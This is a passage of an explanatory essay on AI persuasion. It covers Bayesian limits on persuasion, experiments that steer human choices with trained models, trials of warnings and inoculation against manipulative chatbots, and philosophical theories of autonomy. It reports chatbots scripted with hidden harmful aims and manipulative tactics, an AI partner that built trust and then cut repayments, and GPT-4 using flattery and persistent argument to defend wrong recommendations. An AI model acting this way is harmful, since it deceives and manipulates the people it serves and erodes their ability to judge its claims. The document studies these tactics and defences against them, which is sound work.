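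He can't get a 61st conviction. If the test pointed to one more innocent person, fewer than half of the people in the first column would be guilty, and she would acquit them all.

### The general limit

The judge's average belief after seeing the evidence must equal her starting belief of 0.3, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Her belief falls to 0 four times in ten and rises to 0.5 six times in ten, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

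Let p be the listener's initial belief, t the belief at which she will act, and q the chance that the persuader gets her to t or beyond. Her average belief after persuasion equals p. The successful cases contribute at least q × t to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So p is at least q × t, and q is at most p/t. For the prosecutor, this limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger's scheme is sound, and will invest only if she is 90% sure. The chance of persuading her to invest is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%.

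The limit is even lower for false claims. Out of 100,000 such schemes, 1,000 are sound. Even if the investor accepts all of those, she can accept only about 111 of the 99,000 unsound ones, or 0.11%, before the sound share of her investments drops below 90%.

| Initial belief | Belief needed to act | Highest possible success rate | Highest rate when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 90% | 82% |
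| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

On a close question like the one in the first row, a persuader who chooses the evidence well can win over a perfectly careful person nine times in ten, and nearly as often when the claim is false. But her initial doubt and the standard she sets always affect how often the persuader succeeds. Halving her initial belief halves the highest possible success rate.

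Dishonesty doesn't help the persuader here. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who must report truthfully gains at least as much as one under any other communication rules, because this listener allows for the possibility of lies. More conversations don't help either, since the averaging rule covers the whole series. An AI that could argue equally convincingly for any claim, true or false, wouldn't move her at all, because its arguments would be no evidence of whether the claim was true.

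### Where real listeners fall short

The limit assumes that the listener knows how the persuader selected the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory runs the test up to three times on each defendant and, if a result points to guilt, reports only that result. If the errors are independent, the test will point to guilt at least once for about 57 of the 70 innocent people. A judge who thinks the laboratory ran the test only once will convict about 87 people out of 100. If she knew about the repeats, she would acquit them all, because only about a third of them are guilty.

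People who talk to a chatbot are in a similar position. It picks a few dozen facts about a policy, and they can't see what it left out. They also may not notice when the facts are wrong, as the contest with expert humans showed.

The persuasion experiments suggest that people don't allow fully for this selection. In the American election experiment, the chatbots moved voters towards whichever candidate they argued for. If a careful reasoner knew that a chatbot would argue for one candidate regardless of the facts, she would expect a strong one-sided case. She would move towards that candidate if the case was stronger than expected and away if it was weaker, so on average her support wouldn't change. To the extent that support behaves like a belief, the voters didn't reason this way, unless they had underestimated the case for both candidates.

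The limit also assumes that the persuader can't change what the listener wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that would alter the value of the outcomes to her. A prosecutor who became the judge's friend might get a conviction without affecting her view of the evidence. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may agree to a request to avoid disappointing it. Changing people's aims isn't always unfair, since a charity's appeal may simply make them care more about flood victims. But p/t doesn't limit how often this kind of persuasion can work.

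The remaining assumption is that the listener interprets the evidence correctly. Interpretation is often the very thing a persuader offers.

### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

Estate agents who say that local prices are high because of the schools are connecting two facts that buyers may already know. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses this kind of persuasion. In its model, a listener hears different interpretations of the same facts and adopts whichever one makes those facts most probable.

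In the main example, an investor is evaluating a founder whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially assumes that all the founder's companies have the same fixed chance of success, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. These assumptions, which are correct in the example, give the next company a 57% chance of success. The founder replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That raises the estimate to 80%.

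The investor accepts the founder's story because it fits the record better. The chance of getting exactly this record was 8.3% under the founder's story and 1.7% under the correct one. But the founder chose the point of change after seeing the results, and the investor doesn't correct for that.

Persuasion still has a limit, because a story that moves beliefs further tends to fit the facts less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a customer, Pat, who thinks 20% of investment funds are good and will invest in a fund if the chance that it is good reaches 50%. One fund did well last year. Pat believes 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones do well in a given year, so the chance of a good year is 35% overall, and this fund has a 43% chance of being good. If a broker claims that only good funds ever do well, the chance of a good year falls to at most 20%. Pat rejects that story because it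 fits the fund's good year less well than Pat's own. The most favourable story that fits equally well is that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have good years. It raises Pat's estimate to 57%, and Pat invests.

That 57% is the initial belief (0.20) divided by the probability of the facts on Pat's own view (0.35). By the same calculation, a broker could move the sceptical investor from 1% to 90% only if the investor's own view gave the facts a probability of 1.1% or less. This limit is weaker when the record is long and messy, because the details of any such record are improbable. Even a particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of only about 0.1%. Extra data can therefore let a persuader move the listener further, if the listener will consider a story made to fit it. Rival persuaders reduce how far the listener can be moved, because each needs a story that fits better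 than the other's, and better-fitting stories leave beliefs closer to where they began.

Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, examines a persuader who must speak before the facts are known but can offer several stories. For example, a politician tells supporters both that elections are fair and that they may be rigged. The first story fits better if he wins and the second if he loses, so either result makes supporters more confident that he is the rightful winner. This violates the averaging rule, under which one result would have to lower their confidence.

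If there are two possible truths and two possible observations, a persuader can move a listener who starts at 50% to any belief, whichever observation occurs. More sceptical listeners require more stories. By Aina's theorem, a persuader can take the investor from 1% to 90% regardless of what she sees if there are at least 90 possible observations and a story for each. Each story can account for only about 1.1% of the possibilities, the same limit as before, so it takes 90 stories to cover them all.

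Aina's listener hears 90 contradictory stories without becoming suspicious, which no real investor would do, and Aina shows that several other ways of choosing or combining stories lead to less distorted beliefs. Even so, the result shows how much depends on how we assume the listener interprets information. Override is impossible for a listener who meets all of Kamenica and Gentzkow's conditions, but there may be no limit for one who just picks the best-fitting story. The answer for real people therefore has to come from experiments.

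### Steering choices with a model of the chooser

A persuader with a good enough model of a person wouldn't need a theory of the flaws in that person's decision-making. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested a simple version of this idea in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a game, then had a second AI system learn by trial and error how to steer that network's choices. Finally, they used the second system to steer real people.

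| Task | What the system controlled | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | When each square would pay a reward | People chose the target square 70% of the time | 50% with no preference |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another, 350 times | The order of the shapes | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner over 10 rounds | How much the partner paid back | The partner earned significantly more | A partner who repaid at random |

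In the first task, the system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It typically rewarded the target square early, then placed the other square's rewards where the person was unlikely to look. This is another case of unseen selection, because people judged the squares by the rewards they found and didn't know the system was hiding others. In the investment game, the system played the partner. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and gave nothing back in the last round. A version with a different goal made the two players' earnings more equal.

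The first task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find out whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report the outcome for 3,521 participants in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The winning algorithm was based on a hunch that people like regularity. It assigned rewards to the target square in a predictable pattern, with slowly growing gaps, and broke the pattern off whenever someone tried the other square. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers puts the figure at about 64% for their best fixed schedule, which couldn't react to people's choices.

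A trained network and a method based on a psychological hunch both reached about 70%. This could indicate a ceiling in this task, though the winning designers expect further tuning to improve their algorithm. Participants who followed the pattern also earned less. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

People also differed in how easily they could be steered. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied the square and key-pressing tasks using small neural networks that are easier to interpret. A person's pattern of choices beforehand predicted susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60). They classed 36% of people as resistant, even though the system controlled everything these people saw.

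These games are more like an app that decides when to reward its users than like a conversation. The researchers could collect thousands of nearly identical choices, each with only a few options, while people rarely decide whether to remortgage a house and can ask a relative about it when they do. Steering also works less well on people than on models of them. Dezfouli and colleagues' system got simulated players to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 70% for real players. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) similarly found that image changes computed from machine models sway people, but far less than they sway machines.

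Above all, the participants had little reason to resist being steered. The two squares offered the same number of one-cent rewards, so preferring the target cost them a few cents at most. Steering people towards a square that plainly paid less would be better evidence of override.

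## Resistance, and whether it can be trained

Listeners who know someone is trying to persuade them, and who have something to lose, can defend themselves better than the players in the steering games could. How much better depends on their existing defences and how much training can add to them.

### The parts of resistance

Suppose a budgeting app's chatbot recommends a savings account with a high fee. The user might notice that this is a sales pitch. She might argue back, aloud or in her head, that the fee will use up the interest. She might already know what a reasonable fee is, discount the advice because the app earns a commission, or close the app.

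Any of these defences can work without the others. Someone may see through a sales pitch and still open the account, or suspect nothing and turn it down because of the fee. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it when 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative behaviours. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it. They flagged claims to human feelings or experiences more often, 14% of the time, but still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with those.

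People also differ in which defences they use. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, classified 1,927 messages that 238 people wrote to a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing risky decisions on someone who asked about money. Early in each conversation, a tool began showing the person which tactics the chatbot was using. The last column gives the correlation between how often people sent each type of message and how far their belief moved towards the chatbot's aim.

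| What people did | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the conversation | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Disputed the content | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the chatbot or refused a request | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | −0.08 (could be chance) |

People who pushed back against the chatbot tended to change their views less. But pushing back may not have protected them, because people who already found the chatbot unconvincing had more reason to argue. Those who pushed back disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives, even when a tool pointed out the manipulation.

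The table does not include closing the app because participants had to send at least seven messages. Most experiments on AI persuasion similarly prevent or discourage people from leaving, though leaving is the defence that depends least on the persuader's skill. Smith and colleagues worry that protective tools could also make people less likely to leave, by reassuring them that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot.

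### Vigilance by default

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people are not naturally gullible, so training would not have to build resistance almost from nothing. People learn an enormous amount from what others tell them, but speakers often have something to gain from misleading them. If listeners were hopeless at deciding whom to trust, they would have no reason to keep listening. Since people communicate all the time, they must be good enough at this to benefit from listening on average.

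Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly unconsciously, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. On this view, trust depends on constant, low-level checking.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks that people first accept what they hear and check it afterwards, if at all. His participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they later tended to remember false definitions as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what the words meant. In later experiments by other researchers, the effect disappeared for statements whose falsehood would have mattered to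 the reader.

Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners check what they say. He was replying to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who questioned whether listeners' vigilance does as much to keep communication reliable as the theory requires. If Sperber is right, a persuader with less to fear from listeners has less reason to be honest. A neighbour who lies may lose a friend, whereas someone running a thousand anonymous chatbot accounts can discard any that is exposed.

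The contest with expert humans fits the theory poorly, because listeners there could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But vigilance depends on information such as knowledge of the subject or of the speaker's record, which may be why false arguments did worse in the quiz. The theory gives good reason to expect some resistance to AI, but we can't infer from it how much, because vigilance that helps on average with human speakers might work badly against a new kind of speaker.

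### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could be prepared to resist persuasion roughly as a vaccine prepares the body to resist a disease. In this method, called inoculation, someone warns the listener that a persuasion attempt is coming, then presents a weakened version of it with a rebuttal. For example, a friend might inoculate you against a car dealer's pitch by saying, "They'll tell you another buyer is coming at four. They told me that in March, and the car's still there."

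Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, recounts McGuire's finding that inoculation works better than giving people more arguments for what they already believe. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains supported the method. Smith and colleagues, who used the meta-analysis to plan their own experiment, put its average effects at around 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, or about 9 to 11 points of protection if the standard deviation is 25 points. Inoculation also protected people against arguments it hadn't mentioned. However, Banas and Rains didn't find the link that McGuire's theory predicts between feeling more threatened and resisting more, and the protection had begun to fade by about two weeks.

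Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tracked this fading in five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change lowered participants' estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%. Among those who had first read an inoculating text, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%, so the text must have persuaded them as well as protected them.

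| Time since inoculation | Text about climate change | Online game about fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8–9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | No significant effect |

The figures show the advantage of inoculated people over a control group, in standard deviations. Both text and videos could still work after a month. People's memory of the inoculation predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. That may explain why, in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), protection lasted at least three months when researchers tested people regularly but was no longer significant after two months when they didn't. The tests presumably reminded people of the inoculation.

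Inoculation would be much less useful if it only made people distrust everything. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* discusses a re-analysis of 33 studies with more than 37,000 participants, which found that inoculated people became better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without becoming more distrustful in general. This finding contradicts an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies.

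Nearly all this evidence comes from fixed messages, such as headlines and petitions. Unlike these, a chatbot can answer objections, and it can drop an argument that the listener was ready for and try another. Komissarov proposes inoculating people against the failings of AI with a course that lets them experience those failings, but says nobody has yet tested the idea rigorously.

### Trials against AI persuaders

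The coaching sessions in the contest with experts trained persuaders. Several trials in 2026 tried to protect listeners instead.

The simplest protection is a short warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model set up to change their view on a political topic. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

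The 48% might be too low. The model mostly argued against people's starting positions, and people who give extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. A warning wouldn't prevent that drift, so the reduction in actual persuasion may have been larger. The 48% might also be too high, because some people who had just read about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit they had changed their minds.

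Smith and colleagues got a larger effect by exposing tactics during the conversation. Their tool tagged manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the hidden motive. Among the 488 participants, belief moved towards the chatbot's aim by 15.3 points without the tool and 3.3 points with it. But the tool relied on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

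Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested live warnings from a model that had to detect manipulation from the conversation. The warnings reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the share was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Stopping to write is also a poor substitute for sleeping on a decision, and none of these trials tested that kind of delay.

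The most ambitious training was LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between replies, as a model does in training, and some of the examples involve persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 people to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then faced one of three AI persuaders. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting "Featured" ones.

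The tutorial multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58 (p = .045). If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. But the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to just under 50%. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary. People who did the tutorial scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted, so it isn't clear why the tutorial worked.

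Fan and colleagues see signs that people became more discerning. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial promised more to the charity than the others ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the persuader without a cause ($43, compared with $61). They also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful. I think the payment figures are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused and come from very small groups. Persuasion succeeded less often in all three scenarios, including the charity's, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have built a general resistance that also blocks legitimate persuasion.

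### Labels, and arguing with a machine

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it cited laws on labelling AI-generated content as one way to address the risk. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive, in a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone believed the label.

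Other results are mixed. The survey by Noels and colleagues includes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and another in which the label made little difference for messages tailored to the reader's personality. Judging an argument less persuasive is also different from being less persuaded by it. Overall, labels don't reliably protect people. Warnings may have done better because they gave people a reason to doubt what they were about to read, while a label only identifies the author, and the word "expert" may even have made the message more credible.

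Knowing that the persuader is an AI can even lower resistance. People argued back less when they thought they were discussing a matter of opinion with an AI, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in trying to change the AI's position, which many people in pilot studies regarded as fixed or programmed. But arguing also reminds people of their own reasons, so they lose a defence when they don't argue.

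This fits the labelling result, since readers of a single message have nobody to argue with. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* fits less well, because it reports that talking with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as one. Perhaps people defend a theory they cherish no matter who challenges it, but few feel that strongly about evening exercise.

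Arguing back isn't a complete defence either. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes research on 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, then used a wider range of appeals, sometimes to defend a wrong recommendation. The consultants were checking the model's answers by questioning the model itself, so each check gave it another chance to persuade them. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

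Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so the account is evidence only about the pressure on them. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Still, people learning to counterargue should probably learn to do it away from the persuader, with a search engine, a colleague or a sheet of paper.

### Scoring resistance and openness together

A persistent user can also talk a language model out of correct answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) tests this by recording a model's belief, exposing the model to several rounds of persuasive misinformation and checking the belief again. It also investigates whether further training on cases where models gave in can teach them to recognise persuasive tactics and keep their correct answers.

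A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score for resistance, but it would also ignore users who pointed out real mistakes. To train a model that resists bad persuasion and accepts good persuasion, developers need conversations in which the user is wrong and others in which the user is right, and they have to score the model on both.

The same is true of people, as the quiz with Claude can illustrate. Claude's honest arguments raised the number of correct answers by 12 per 100, and its dishonest ones lowered it by 15. A course that halved both effects would harm someone whose chatbot is honest nine times in ten, because her gain would fall from about 9 correct answers per 100 to about 5. If her chatbot were dishonest nine times in ten, the course would help her by reducing her loss from about 12 to about 6. A trial that included only the dishonest chatbot would not detect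 the harm.

Most of the trials can't show whether training affects harmful and beneficial persuasion differently. Smith and colleagues tested only a harmful chatbot. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work. Fan and colleagues included a good cause and a bad one, but had too few participants to show whether the tutorial's effect differed between the two.

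### Does protection shrink as persuaders get stronger?

The most informative experiment on override would give listeners the same training in resisting persuasion, then expose them to persuaders of different strengths. If a strong enough persuader can override resistance, the benefit of training should shrink towards zero as the persuader improves.

Researchers would have to choose carefully how to measure the benefit. Suppose the LLMimic tutorial multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58, however strong the persuader.

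| Success with untrained listeners | Success with trained listeners | Benefit of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| 50% | 37% | 13 points |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 points |

The training's benefit in percentage points almost disappears at the bottom of the table, even though its effect on the odds is the same throughout. This is the smooth saturation of the earlier model. An odds ratio that rose towards 1 would be a different and more worrying result, because a stronger persuader would then be bypassing what people had learned. To distinguish the two, researchers would need requests that people often refuse even from the strongest persuader, since the training can show little benefit when nearly everyone agrees.

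None of these trials varied the strength of the persuader while keeping everything else the same. Orchinik and Rand came closest, using GPT-4.1 in one experiment and the newer Grok 4.5 in the other. They found no significant variation in the percentage reduction across topics and experiments. But GPT-4.1 discussed housing and Grok 4.5 discussed fifteen other political questions, so a difference between the topics could have hidden a difference between the models.

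## What it is to be in control of a change of mind

A course that makes people harder to persuade may protect them from bad influence or only make them harder to teach. To tell which, researchers need to know whether people were in control when they changed their minds. Outside influence alone doesn't remove control, because everyone's opinions have outside causes, such as parents and books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the central problem as separating influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of lost control, but not on why they count as lost control.

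Most of their theories concern desires and actions, because they grew out of debates about free will and moral responsibility. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) explicitly leaves open whether its theory also covers how people form beliefs. Applying these theories to persuasion therefore takes them a little beyond their original purpose.

### Four people who changed their minds

A student thinks that prime numbers must run out, because large numbers have so many possible divisors. A chatbot shows her Euclid's proof that they don't. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. She checks each step, and afterwards she can't make herself believe that there is a largest prime.

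A voter opposes a new runway at her local airport. Over two weeks a chatbot gives her 300 true facts in favour of it and leaves out everything against it. For the first few evenings she looks things up. Eventually she is too tired to bother, and she comes to support the runway.

A teacher has always thought that people have strong duties to their relatives. He talks to a companion app every evening for eight months and comes to think these duties are sentimental nonsense. He stops visiting his father, and he likes the person he has become.

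A hypnotist tells a volunteer to open a window when a clock strikes and to forget the instruction. An hour later the clock strikes and she opens the window. When a friend asks why, she says the room was stuffy. Real hypnosis is less reliable than this, but nearly everyone would agree that in this example something has gone wrong with her control.

Philosophers known as incompatibilists hold that people don't govern themselves at all if causes beyond their control fully determine what they do. If they are right, and such causes do determine what people do, the student has no more control than the hypnotist's volunteer. Their view may be correct, but it can't help anyone tell one persuader from another.

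### Wanting the desires one acts on

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. More often, people want a particular desire to determine what they do, as when someone with a deadline wants to act on his desire to work. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition, and he thinks that only someone who can form them counts as a person.

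Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who all take a drug they can't resist. The first hates his addiction and fights it, so when he gives in he is a helpless bystander to a desire he rejects. The second never considers which of his desires he would prefer to act on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to animals and very young children. The third is delighted to be an addict and would restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would win whatever he wanted. In Frankfurt's view he still takes the drug freely, since he has made the craving his own.

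The theory works best for the unwilling addict, because it explains how people can act on their own desire and still feel that an outside force has moved them. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) explains the same conflict through values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing it.

Like the willing addict, the student approves of being moved by something she can't resist, in her case a proof. She wants to be someone whom proofs convince, so on Frankfurt's theory she is in control. The theory also counts the voter as in control if she is glad she changed her mind, even though she never heard the other side, but not if she agreed only to end the argument and wishes she hadn't.

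The volunteer at the window is a harder case, because she has no objection to wanting fresh air. Frankfurt allows that people may need no reflection or struggle to act on the desires they want to have, so she may well pass his test too. As Christman points out, hypnosis changes what people prefer without stopping them from doing it.

The teacher is the hardest case. He endorses his new values, but an app that could change his values could also have changed his opinion of them. Asking whether he endorses his endorsement raises the same problem again, since the app could have changed that too. Frankfurt argues that a wholehearted commitment ends this regress because it leaves no further question open, but a patient persuader might also produce the wholeheartedness.

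Frankfurt seems ready to accept this. In a footnote, he suggests that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. Similarly, two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. This is a defensible view of blame, and the teacher's father has every right to feel hurt. But as a view of control, it has the odd implication that persuaders would take away people's control only when they persuaded them incompletely, because thorough persuasion would leave people pleased with the result.

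The philosopher Gerald Dworkin originally held that people are autonomous only if they identify with their desires and nobody manipulated them into doing so. This leaves open what counts as manipulation. In a 1988 book he dropped identification and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. Christman objects that it is unclear what this capacity requires.

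### How the attitude came about

Defenders of Frankfurt can accept that induced endorsement is enough for control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls biting "a fairly large bullet". The alternative is to hold that control also depends on the person's history.

An example by the philosopher Alfred Mele shows why the history of a change of mind might matter. Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher, devoted to her subject. Beth is just as gifted but would rather spend her time on other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values overnight with copies of Ann's. In the morning both women endorse a life of work equally firmly, and nobody could tell from Beth's present desires that anything was wrong, because her values differ from Ann's only in how she came to have them.

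Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 conditions for autonomy. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The reflection must also be free of self-deception and minimally rational, which for Christman means roughly that it contains no obvious inconsistencies.

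The student passes easily, because examining how her belief arose means going through the proof again, which makes her surer. The voter probably fails, because she was too tired to reflect and would object if she saw what the chatbot had left out. Another voter could have read the same 300 facts and passed if she had known from the start that she was hearing the airport's case and had planned to hear the opponents the following week.

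The volunteer fails as well, unless she wanted this to happen. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting has no complaint when it works. Christman argues that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way.

It is hard to decide whether the teacher's earlier or later self should review his history. Suppose he reads the transcripts and finds that the app praised him whenever he cancelled a visit and changed the subject whenever he missed his father. He would have been furious in the first month, but by the eighth he may think the app was kindly helping him get over his guilt. Christman notes that conditioning can be strong enough to control how people react when they learn about it, so he excludes inhibited reflection.

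But the fact that the teacher's earlier self would have been horrified doesn't by itself show a loss of control. A woman who leaves a strict sect after months of talking to a friend would also have been horrified at the start, and few people would conclude that the friend had taken away her control. Christman needs a way to tell distorted reflection from a sincere change of standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is very difficult to do this without presupposing the autonomy that is meant to be explained.

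Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out Christman's revised theory from 2009, which tests whether people would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection on how they came to hold it. People are alienated from a value if they feel and judge that it can't be part of an acceptable story of their own life. Quante finds this ambiguous. If mild discomfort counts as alienation, almost nobody is autonomous, but if only deep alienation counts, the test excludes hardly anyone. He prefers to presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a reason to doubt it. In the teacher's case, the transcripts would be such a reason, but his change of values alone would not.

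People can also acquire an attitude in a perfectly good way and lose control of it later. *Beyond History* credits Mele with distinguishing between control over developing an attitude, control over keeping it, and control over its influence on behaviour. Someone might decide after careful thought to use a companion app and find a year later that they can't stop.

### Whether reasons would have made a difference

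A third approach examines the process that produced a decision. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". People have it when their action comes from a process that is their own and that responds suitably to reasons.

Guidance control doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose a man commits a murder for his own reasons while a neuroscientist stands by, ready to force him if he wavers. He never wavers, so the neuroscientist does nothing. The man couldn't have avoided the murder, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if the neuroscientist hadn't been there. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, concludes that responsibility depends on how the action actually came about, not on which alternatives were open.

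Responding to reasons requires both receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain receptivity with a person who buys a $50 concert ticket. To be receptive, the buyer must be able to see that a price of $5 million would be a sufficient reason not to buy. It would be baffling if the buyer saw this at $5 million but not at $6 million, so Fischer and Ravizza require the reasons a person recognises to form an understandable pattern. Some of those reasons must also be moral.

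They demand much less of reactivity. The same process need only lead the person, in at least one possible situation, to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. They think a process that can react to one such reason can react to any. A stricter rule, requiring people to follow every sufficient reason, would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong.

In the student's case, this theory brings out whether her belief depends on the quality of the argument, which the other theories leave in the background. Suppose the chatbot had told her that multiplying the primes on a list and adding 1 always produces a new prime. That is false, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. If she would have noticed that the claim didn't follow, her belief does depend on the quality of the argument. She can't resist the real proof because she can see that it is sound,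 so her belief results from her own judgement, and good judgement here means being unable to resist.

Another student might accept any argument with enough symbols in it. He could read the same proof, form the same true belief and be equally unable to doubt it, but he would have far less control over his change of mind. A test like the one with 2 + 2 = 5 would distinguish the two students.

Several philosophers treat responding well to reasons differently from responding badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on autonomy, Susan Wolf argues that people aren't accountable for failing to respond to reasons if causes beyond their control determined the failure. But she doesn't think that people who respond correctly need to have been free to go wrong. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* similarly argues that governing oneself always depends on the capacity to govern oneself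 well.

The volunteer isn't responding to reasons if she would have opened the window even in a blizzard. But she might have left it shut if a cat had been asleep on the sill, which would meet the low standard for reactivity. Mele raised the same difficulty with Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years. Fred would run outside if the house caught fire, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard he can be responsible for staying in. Fischer is willing to raise the standard so that only responses to less extreme reasons count, though he admits it may be hard to say where the line falls.

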